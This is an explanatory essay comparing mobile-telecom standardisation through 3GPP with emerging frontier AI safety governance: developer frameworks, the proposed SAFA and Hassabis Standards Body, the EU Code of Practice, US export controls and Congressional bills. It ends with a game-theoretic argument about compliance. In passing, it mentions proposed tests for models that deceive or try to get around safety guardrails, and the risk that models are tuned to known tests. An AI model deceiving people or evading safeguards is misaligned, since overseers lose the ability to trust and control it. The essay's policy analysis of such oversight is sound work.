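# Could Telecom-Style Standards Bodies Coordinate Safety Requirements for Frontier AI?

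## How mobile phone standards are made

A technical standard is a published description of how a product or process must work, detailed enough that companies that have never dealt with each other can make compatible products. Firms and others agree on these documents through standards bodies, which write them for products such as screw threads, shipping containers and electrical plugs. Most of the work on mobile phone standards takes place in one such body, the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), where competing manufacturers and network operators jointly write the specifications for each new kind of network, from 3G in the late 1990s to the 6G systems now in preparation. 3GPP comes up in debates about how to govern artificial intelligence because it has kept rivals from Asia, Europe and North America working on a common set of documents for 28 years.

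A phone maker has little choice about following the standard. Radio signals pick up errors in transit, so the transmitter adds calculated extra bits to each message, which the receiver uses to find and correct the errors. This is called channel coding. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (Rowshan, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes how 4G relied mainly on turbo codes and 5G moved to two other families, polar codes and LDPC codes. A receiver built for one family cannot decode another, so if a manufacturer invented a better code and adopted it alone, no base station could decode its phones' signals. Phones must also follow the standard's timing. In the second-generation system GSM, phones take turns transmitting on a frequency in bursts of 0.577 milliseconds, and a phone that did not keep to the shared timing would interfere with other phones' calls.

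### From national systems to 3GPP

The first mobile networks had no common standard. The Japanese company NTT opened one in 1979 and Ameritech opened one in Chicago in 1983. Other companies soon followed, each with its own specifications. In Europe, Britain and Ireland used TACS, the Nordic countries NMT, Germany C-Netz and France Radiocom 2000. A British phone stopped working at the English Channel, according to Engaging with Communications' *GSM (2nd Generation Mobiles)*, a page on telephone history.

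In *The Road To GSM* (2007), Thomas Haug described Europe in 1982 as a very fragmented market of strictly regulated monopolies, where roaming abroad raised legal as well as technical complications. Haug, an engineer, chaired the GSM committee for its first ten years. In 1982 the Netherlands and the Nordic countries took the problem to CEPT, the conference of Europe's postal and telephone administrations. Haug recalled in Ericsson's company history that the alternative was to "go on living with incompatible systems for the rest of the 20th century". CEPT set up a working group called the Groupe Spécial Mobile, and its initials became the name of the standard.

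GSMA's *Our history*, a chronology by the mobile operators' association, shows how much political help the engineers behind GSM had. European heads of state endorsed the project in 1986, and the European Commission proposed reserving a band of radio spectrum for it. The committee settled the basic parameters in February 1987. That September, 15 signatories from 13 countries committed in writing to deploying the system, before the detailed specifications were finished. The newly created European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) then took over the committee, and the first commercial GSM network opened in Finland in 1991. So the shared standard that 3GPP later inherited was developed with reserved spectrum and promised customers, neither of which a committee of competing firms could have supplied by itself.

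3GPP began in December 1998, when standards organizations from several regions agreed to develop a third-generation system based on GSM's core network. A parallel project, 3GPP2, wrote the specifications for CDMA2000, a competing 3G system for upgrading networks found mainly in the United States. 3GPP2 remained active until 2013. By its own description, 3GPP became the focal point for the vast majority of mobile systems only with 4G and 5G.

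### Who does what

Three kinds of organization share the work. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, sets the minimum performance for each generation of mobile networks. For 6G, which the ITU calls IMT-2030, an expert group agreed on draft requirements in February 2026. ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026) describes 20 minimum requirements, seven of them new, and gives 1 December 2026 as the date of the meeting to consider formal approval. The ITU says the requirements "do not restrict implementation approaches", so developers can choose how to meet them. Samsung Research's *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization* compares the requirements to an entrance exam. Companies and industry associations will submit candidate technologies from early 2027, and the ITU will then evaluate each one against the requirements.

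3GPP writes the specifications for the radio link, the core network (the part that checks subscribers and routes their calls and data) and the services that run on top. It submits only the radio part to the ITU, the UN agency that evaluates it. According to IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21 which will specify 6G RAN, Core* (2026), 3GPP chose not to submit its 5G core network specifications to the ITU, to get them to market quickly, and will probably do the same for 6G. The ITU therefore has less control over the technology than its role as evaluator suggests, because 3GPP specifies the rest of the system without it.

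3GPP's specifications become standards only when a recognized standards organization publishes them as its own. 3GPP is not a legal entity, and it says its specifications have "no legal standing" until then. Seven regional bodies publish them: ARIB and TTC in Japan, ATIS in the United States, CCSA in China, ETSI in Europe, TSDSI in India and TTA in South Korea. Under 3GPP's *Working Procedures* (2025), these bodies use their best endeavours to convert each specification promptly and are urged not to change its technical content. ETSI's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022), for example, is 3GPP's own manual on how to write specifications, reissued with an ETSI cover and number.

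3GPP handles national law separately. When a country or region has its own regulatory requirement, 3GPP must include it in the specifications as an option. The technical groups work out how networks can meet the requirement, but under 3GPP's rules they are not to debate whether it belongs in the specifications.

### The committees

A company joins 3GPP by joining one of the seven regional bodies and registering through it. As an individual member, it agrees to contribute to the work and to use the results "to the extent feasible". Membership reached 700 in May 2020. Most members come from industry, but public agencies can also take part. The US First Responder Network Authority attended the December 2025 meetings to represent the emergency services, as Lipford reports for the agency in *3GPP completes Release 19, while progress begins on 6G work*.

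The drafting happens in working groups, where engineers from the member companies go through proposals line by line. It is a large operation. One week of meetings in Maastricht in August 2024 drew over 1,900 experts to 16 working groups. The working groups report to three technical specification groups:

- Radio Access Networks (RAN) covers the link between phone and base station.
- Services and System Aspects (SA) covers the overall architecture, including security, and coordinates the other two.
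- Core Network and Terminals (CT) covers the protocols, the exact messages that phones and network equipment exchange.

All three hold a plenary meeting every quarter to approve what the working groups submit. More than 590 delegates attended the June 2026 meeting in Singapore. The Project Co-ordination Group ranks above them, and the regional bodies hold the votes in it. It meets at least twice a year, sets the overall time frame, gives final adoption to new projects and hears appeals. Six industry associations, including the GSMA, have a separate status as Market Representation Partners and advise on market requirements.

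3GPP describes its work as contribution-driven. A permanent support team manages the documents, but the technical substance comes from members who send engineers and write papers. If a project makes no progress for about six months, for example because nobody contributes, the responsible group automatically considers stopping it. Even if every member thinks a topic is worthwhile, it will not get far unless at least one is willing to pay for the work.

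### One feature, from proposal to specification

Extended reality, which includes virtual and augmented reality, illustrates how a new function is added to the standard. Headsets need high data rates and very short delays at the same time, which ordinary mobile networks struggle to provide. A company that wants the standard to address this must propose a work item, the formal description of a task. Under the rules, at least four individual members must sign the proposal, and they are expected to help do the work. Big projects attract many more supporters. For example, 56 companies co-signed the first 6G radio study, which the RAN group approved in December 2024, according to Converge Digest's *3GPP Approves 6G Study Item, Advancing Global Standardization Efforts*. The proposal also names a rapporteur, who will edit the text and answer questions about it. Once a technical specification group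 has approved the item, other members have until the end of the following month to object before the Project Co-ordination Group adopts it.

The work then moves through three stages, requirements, architecture and protocols, each usually with a study phase before the binding text. Westphal, Hong and colleagues (2023) traced extended reality's progress through these stages in *Networking for the Metaverse*. The requirements group, SA1, had set out what users would need from the network, through projects including one on services that combine touch with sound and vision. Based on SA1's conclusions, the architecture group, SA2, opened its own project on how to divide the work between parts of the network. The protocol stage had hardly begun, with only one of the CT working groups starting to study it. A feature can therefore be well advanced in one group before another has done much work on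 it.

Within each stage, the rapporteur starts with a draft numbered 0.0.0 and revises it from meeting to meeting. When the working group judges the draft about 60 percent stable, it becomes version 1.0.0 and goes to the plenary for information. At about 80 percent, it becomes version 2.0.0 and goes to the plenary for approval. These percentages are "obviously subjective", according to the manual. Approval normally takes consensus, which 3GPP defines as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. If consensus fails, a vote is possible. An approved specification takes the number of the release it belongs to, so a new document for Release 18 becomes version 18.0.0.

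From then on, the specification can be changed only through a change request, a formal proposal to amend the text that gives the reason for the change and the consequences of not making it. Any individual member can submit one, and the plenary accepts or rejects each request as a whole. Once the release is frozen, 3GPP stops adding functions and normally considers only essential corrections. A typical correction fixes an ambiguous passage that two manufacturers could read differently, which would make their equipment incompatible. The rules are strict because industry, according to the manual, implements the specifications almost in parallel with the writing of them, and a late change can affect a chip that somebody has already designed.

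### Releases and generations

The public knows mobile networks by generation, such as 3G, 4G and 5G. A new generation of network technology replaces the last about every ten years. 3GPP's engineers work in smaller units called releases. Each release is a dated package of specifications complete enough to build a whole mobile system from, and several releases make up one generation. 3GPP starts each release well before it has finished the previous one.

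| Generation | ITU's name for it | ITU requirements | 3GPP releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3G | IMT-2000 | 1999 | From Release 99 |
| 4G | IMT-Advanced | 2008 | From Release 10; Releases 8 and 9 brought in its forerunner, LTE |
| 5G | IMT-2020 | 2015 | From Release 15; Release 18 began "5G-Advanced" |
| 6G | IMT-2030 | 2026 (draft) | From Release 21 |

The years and releases given for 3G to 5G come from Rowshan and colleagues. Their fuller list also includes 2.5G, 2.75G, 3.5G, 3.75G, 3.9G and 4.5G, which suggests how approximate the generations are. Release 21 will contain both the first 6G specifications and further work on 5G, so a single release will cover parts of two generations. 3GPP considers the generations an adequate way to describe a type of network but measures real progress by releases.

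Old equipment also has to keep working. 3GPP tries to make each release compatible with earlier and later ones, and many operators began 5G service by connecting phones to 4G and 5G equipment at once. Operators add a new generation to a working network and may run the old one beside it for years.

### The proposal to copy it for AI

In November 2024, Bruno Galmar suggested 3GPP as a model for governing artificial intelligence. Galmar teaches at National Central University in Taiwan and worked on 3G phones as a junior engineer from 2003 to 2005. France was preparing an international AI summit and wanted a worldwide organization that would, among other things, define AI standards. Arthur Mensch, who heads the French AI company Mistral, had remarked that global governance has historically not been easy to set up, and had cited open-source software as a case where it worked. In *Achieving Global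 AI Governance*, Galmar offered 3GPP as another. If the aim was to spread AI across the world as mobile phones had spread, he asked, "why not follow the 3GPP example?" Galmar thought the regional bodies behind 3GPP could also take the lead on some of the technical standards for AI, since the two industries are so close.

The same article gives a reason for caution. When 2G and 3G arrived, the public worried that radio waves from phones and masts might harm health, and safety guidelines dealt with that. Galmar recalls no discussion of social harm and no document that assessed it. The specifications on Galmar's desk described how to keep a video running smoothly as a user moved from one network to another. Twenty years later, Galmar sees students who cannot put their phones down and suspects that smooth playback contributed. This is one engineer's memory of a junior job, and Galmar does not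 blame the industry alone for phone addiction. But the concern fits the way 3GPP works. Galmar's article places the manufacturers and operators among the Market Representation Partners, who only advise, but under the rule book they are the individual members, who propose the work and write the text. An outsider with a concern about society would need four of these members to sign before a committee took it up as a project.

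The first half of Galmar's question also assumes that the aim is to spread a technology worldwide. 3GPP's procedures suit that aim well, because the engineers who agreed on channel codes and burst timings were working to get phones onto the market. A safety requirement for a frontier AI model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached) sets out what its developer must test, prevent, report or withhold, and sometimes it will mean keeping a finished product off the market.

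## Who sets safety requirements for frontier AI in 2026

Frontier AI has no single set of specifications that every company works from, as telecom does with 3GPP's. As of December 2026, each leading developer follows a safety policy it wrote itself. Three US states and the European Union have laws that rely on those policies, and the White House has intervened in individual model releases. Several plans for more uniform requirements are under way, including three bills in Congress and an industry body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch within months.

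### Developers' own rules

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer ties its safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models reach. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The frameworks differ in detail but use much the same method. The developer picks a few kinds of severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and describes the level of capability at which a model would substantially increase the danger of each. It then tests new models against those levels. If a model reaches one, the developer should not release it until stronger safeguards are in place, such as tighter limits on what it will answer or better protection against theft of the model.

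The developer makes every decision in this process, including whether to change the policy. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all weakened or sidestepped safety promises they had made within the past two years. ARI is an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, so it has reason to stress such failures, but at least one change is easy to check. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company would understandably want that clause, because a safeguard that only one developer adopts may drive customers away without making the world much safer. A requirement that applied to every developer would remove this problem.

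California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Developers still largely decide what goes into their frameworks. ARI complains that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

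The developers also have a joint organization, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members compare testing methods and publish technical reports, and since 2025 they have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. In 3GPP's terms, the Forum does the study phase but does not write binding text, and it has no power to make members adopt anything.

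### Hassabis's Standards Body

The heads of two Forum members proposed something stronger in July 2026. In a Financial Times article on 1 July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a US-led international forum that would set accepted standards and share the technology with countries and companies that followed them. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) pointed out that he did not say how the standards would be enforced. Inspectors can examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, but outsiders see very little of what happens in the data center where a developer trains a model.

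Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more detailed plan on 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He asked the United States to set up a Standards Body for frontier AI, with a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would first choose a set of benchmarks to decide which models it covered. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer let others download it. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

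At first, developers would volunteer their frontier-class models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It would also test for deception and for attempts to get around safety guardrails. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. Hassabis suggested updating the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the early ones, but the body would eventually need tests that developers had not seen, because they can tune a model to do well on tests they know.

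The body's most far-reaching power, which the essay mentions only briefly, would be to coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), based on an interview with Hassabis, mentions this power in its opening sentence.

Hassabis wants one body to do jobs that telecom splits among separate organizations. The ITU sets performance targets and 3GPP writes specifications, but neither decides whether a particular phone may go on sale. His proposed body would define the class of product, write the tests, help run them and, in the second phase, control access to the market. It would need far more trust than 3GPP does, which is one reason its funding matters.

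Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, since the body would have to pay for top researchers and a great deal of computing power. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argued that industry funding would create a conflict of interest. Nguyen was formerly chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi advised the federal standards institute NIST on AI. The three compared the arrangement to credit rating, where companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that grade them, which damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. They proposed letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for any of the work of writing specifications. 3GPP could not meet that condition, because its members employ the engineers who draft its specifications.

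Within about a week, according to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and its AI chief Mustafa Suleyman had endorsed the proposal, and Altman and Elon Musk had each called it thoughtful. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported that Hassabis had discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and rival developers, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year.

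### From a White House order to SAFA

For a few weeks the government seemed likely to set it up. Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled.

Two accounts, both drawing on reporting by the technology news site The Information, emphasize different reasons why the draft stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in the Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, pointed to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations could easily be true. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards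 among themselves before the government did anything more.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies' discussions began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

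According to 李's summary, SAFA would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and set up a system for accrediting independent auditors. Specifying how to carry out the commitments is the task closest to 3GPP's work, since it would turn loosely worded promises into text precise enough for two companies to implement in the same way.

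In September, the working group also had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. They wanted SAFA to add its own tests and had not agreed on how to divide the work. The group had not settled membership either. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. The first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Stan noted that the plan did not yet specify any enforcement powers.

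The group had discussed candidates for the top positions, including former US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. It had not yet approached all of them. As of early December, there was no public sign of a launch.

Outsiders have already attacked the plan, and the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". 李 cites a different doubt from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding a new institution that may do little about it. SAFA's founders all belong to the Forum, so the new body has to do something that the Forum cannot. The model they chose for it suggests that they intend it to have some authority over its members.

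### How FINRA works, and how 3GPP differs

That model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members, whose fees fund it. It licenses people who sell securities, monitors trading for manipulation and insider dealing, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

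FINRA's power comes from federal law. The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join a registered association, and in practice FINRA is the only one. Its examiners visit firms on a regular cycle, more often where they see more risk, and can demand records and testimony. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm for violations, and a firm that loses its membership generally loses its business. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest penalty at the time, partly because outages had locked customers out of their accounts during the market turmoil of March 2020.

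The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit its rule changes to the SEC, and most need approval. A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to the courts. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise government power without supervision. FINRA's board also has more public governors than industry governors, though Nguyen and colleagues note a concern that the public governors can develop their own conflicts of interest.

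| | FINRA | 3GPP | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that trade securities with the public | Voluntary | Undecided |
| Supervising agency | The SEC | None | None planned |
| Inspections | Regular examinations, with power to demand records | None | Undecided whether it will test models |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None | Not specified |
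| Final say on rules | FINRA's board, usually with SEC approval | Members, normally by consensus | Undecided |

SAFA's plans so far look more like 3GPP than FINRA in the features that give FINRA its authority. Like FINRA, SAFA would be an industry-funded rule-maker, but it lacks the compulsion and supervision that Congress established for FINRA. 3GPP manages without these because phones must follow its standard to connect to the network. AI developers have no such technical reason to comply with safety requirements, since a model works equally well if it skips a safety test.

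Hassabis's essay addressed this gap with a second phase, in which no frontier model could enter the US market without passing. But a private association cannot close a market to its competitors by itself, so that phase would need an act of Congress or some other government action. The government's part of the plan has stalled.

### The formal standards route

Another project follows procedures much closer to 3GPP's. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to help write a standard called *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, accredits the organizations that write US standards. One of these, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), is developing the standard by consensus. It will cover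 every stage of managing risks to public safety and security from the most advanced general-purpose systems, including their potential to aid cyberattacks and biological threats.

The Frontier Model Forum supports the work, and its executive director, Chris Meserole, said the standard would ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". At INCITS the developers would work with academics and civil society groups, whereas SAFA's working group reportedly represents three companies. The weakness of such standards is that they are voluntary, so a developer has to follow one only if a law, a contract or a customer requires it.

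The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them. Its safety and security chapter requires each signatory to write and apply a safety framework. Signing is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it is still bound by the Act and must show that it complies in some other way.

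The Code is a stopgap until there is a harmonised standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, firms that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the EU law it covers unless somebody shows otherwise. That gives firms a strong reason to follow the standard, even though it is voluntary. The Code carries no such presumption. The three bodies that can write harmonised standards are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which is also 3GPP's European partner. Their first AI standards are behind schedule and mostly concern high-risk uses such as hiring software, so frontier developers still rely on the Code.

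The Code's authority comes from the European Commission, which enforces the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn from the EU market. So Europe already has the arrangement that SAFA's founders first wanted, in which outside experts work out the details and a public authority backs them. In Europe, however, the experts do not answer to the developers.

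### Testing and release decisions in Washington

The US government has no comparable statute, but it has still influenced which models reach the public. CAISI has tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Nguyen and colleagues write that each company now grants access at its own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. CAISI's legal position is also fragile. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, and Congress has yet to write it into law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

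On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The order expressly says it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both for a time and restored Fable 5 around the start of July. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the general release of its GPT-5.6 models and agreed to offer them first to government-approved partners. ARI and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, both call the result a de facto licensing system.

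In June the Commerce Department stopped two products, and lawmakers could not find out which requirement they had failed. Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026) describes a letter in which four House members from both parties asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria. In August five Democratic senators complained of opaque standards, according to Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). 3GPP, by contrast, publishes thousands of pages of requirements that anyone can read, but it cannot stop a product.

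The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October, has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). SAFA plans to accredit auditors but may not exist by then, so developers will probably have to choose their auditors before there is an agreed way to judge their quality. ARI thinks there is no real private market for such audits yet, and wants the government to do the checking itself until one develops.

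### Three bills in Congress

All three frontier AI bills now before Congress would replace these improvised arrangements with a statute. Comparing the bills in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, Hashim and colleagues found that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to establish evaluations for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on who does the testing and whether the government writes the safety standards.

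The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three proposals and is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy. She and Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities and set a required level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.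 The emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a press release on 3 December (Targeted News Service). The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give the summer's de facto licensing a legal basis. Private firms called independent verification organizations would do the checking.

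Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on these organizations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Its first version, introduced in July, had sponsors from both parties and set duties according to developer size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A summary of that version lists required reports on each new model's capabilities and risks, federal licenses for the verification organizations, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte, the Republican who led it in July, has not formally joined the new version.

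The bills differ in how much they would leave for an industry standards body to do. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would write the standards and run the tests, so a body like SAFA could do little more than advise. Verification organizations need a standard to verify against. Where the law does not supply one, as in the FRONTIER Act, a standard from SAFA or INCITS could become the working rule without anyone in government having written it. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress.

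| Arrangement | Who writes the requirements | Who tests | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | Each developer | Mostly the developer | The developer; state authorities where state law applies |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody; it publishes guidance | Its members, separately | Nobody |
| Hassabis's Standards Body (proposed) | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, passing would be a condition of US deployment |
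| SAFA (planned) | SAFA | Third parties, and possibly SAFA | Not specified |
| INCITS standard (in drafting) | A committee open to industry, government, academia and civil society | Left to users of the standard | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts | Developers and outside evaluators; the Commission can run its own evaluations | European Commission, under the AI Act |
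| US executive action | Commerce Department and White House, with no published criteria for the June controls | CAISI and other agencies; from 31 December, also auditors that developers hire | Commerce Department, through export controls |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Department, through CAISI | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary, who could block a release |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification organizations | The regulator, by refusing approval |
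| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No binding federal safety standards | Licensed verification organizations | Federal government, which could block dangerous models; in the July version, also state attorneys general |

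## Why rival firms follow a shared standard

A phone becomes more useful to its owner as the number of people and services it can reach grows, which economists call a network effect. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, distinguish the direct effect, which comes from the other people on the network, from an indirect one, in which a large group of users attracts companies that make compatible products. A manufacturer whose phone cannot connect gets neither benefit, however good the phone is otherwise, so manufacturers follow the shared standard without a regulator having to inspect or fine them.

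### Fighting over the standard, then following it

Rivals can still disagree about which standard to adopt. Suppose two manufacturers must each choose between technologies A and B. Firm 1 has spent years developing A, and Firm 2 has spent years on B. The numbers below are profits, with Firm 1's listed first.

| | Firm 2 chooses A | Firm 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 chooses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
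| Firm 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If Firm 1 expects Firm 2 to choose A, it gets 3 by matching and nothing otherwise. If it expects Firm 2 to choose B, it does best to abandon its own technology and take 2. Firm 2 faces the same choice in reverse. The firms have reason to fight over which standard is chosen, since the winner gets 3 and the loser 2. But once both expect the same standard, neither can gain by leaving it, so neither has a reason to cheat. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium.

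How hard firms fight depends on the prize for winning, which is 1 in this table. Farrell and Simcoe point out that when the prize is close to zero, a meeting may be enough to settle the matter. The prize can come from equipment a firm has already sold, from patent royalties, or from a head start in development. Some firms tried to delay Wi-Fi standards because a rival was closer to having products ready.

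The zeros in the table overstate the loss when a whole industry splits into camps. The cellular technologies CDMA and TDMA (GSM's timed bursts are a form of TDMA) competed without a clear winner, and each gained a significant share of the world market. A lone manufacturer that followed neither would have done much worse.

In *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, Farrell and Saloner (1988) compared two ways for firms to choose a shared technology. In a committee, firms negotiate before they commit themselves. Under market leadership, firms do not talk, but one makes an irrevocable choice and the others may follow it. In their model, the committee was slower but more likely to get everyone onto the same technology, and it performed better even when they put a value on speed. A hybrid, in which firms negotiated but could also commit on their own, did better still.

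Committees are slow partly because members can gain by waiting. In a separate paper, Farrell and Simcoe describe the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which the backers of each technology argue or hold out until one side concedes. The committee usually has no power to enforce the result, but its approval signals that members intend to adopt the technology. There is some evidence that this signal matters. Rysman and Simcoe found that patents disclosed to a standards body drew more citations from later patents after the body endorsed the technology.

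Krasner, a political scientist, made a similar argument about governments in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), which covers broadcasting, radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite observation of the earth. He argued that the main obstacle was disagreement over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose. The Pareto frontier is the set of arrangements in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, like the outcomes (3, 2) and (2, 3) above. The countries' relative power largely decided which point they got. Governments agreed on rules for spectrum and telecommunications, where no country could settle the matter alone, but formed no regime for radio broadcasting, where power was lopsided and they disagreed on basic principles. A common interest in having some standard therefore doesn't guarantee one, but the agreements that do emerge are fairly stable.

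### Why a safety requirement is different

Now suppose the two firms develop frontier AI models, and each must decide whether to meet a safety requirement, such as a month of testing before release. A firm that skips the testing saves money and can take customers from a rival that is still testing.

| | Firm 2 complies | Firm 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 complies | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm 1 skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

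If Firm 2 complies, Firm 1 gets 3 by complying and 4 by skipping. If Firm 2 skips, Firm 1 gets 1 by complying and 2 by skipping. Each firm gets one more by skipping whatever its rival does, so both skip and get 2, although both would get 3 if they complied. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Even if the firms sat on a committee and agreed unanimously that everyone should test, each would still have the same reason to skip.

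A model works just as well when its developer has skipped a test, so someone has to detect the violation and punish it. Let *q* be the chance of detection and *P* the penalty, in the same units as the table. A firm that skips expects to lose *qP*. If its rival complies, the firm gets 3 by complying and an expected 4 − *qP* by skipping. If its rival skips, it gets 1 by complying and an expected 2 − *qP* by skipping. In both cases, complying is better only when *qP* is greater than 1.

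With a 25 percent chance of detection, the penalty must therefore exceed 4, which is everything the firm would earn by skipping while its rival complied. With a 5 percent chance, it must exceed 20. SAFA could raise the chance of detection by accrediting auditors. But Stan reported no enforcement powers, so the expected penalty would remain zero unless bad publicity acted as a penalty.

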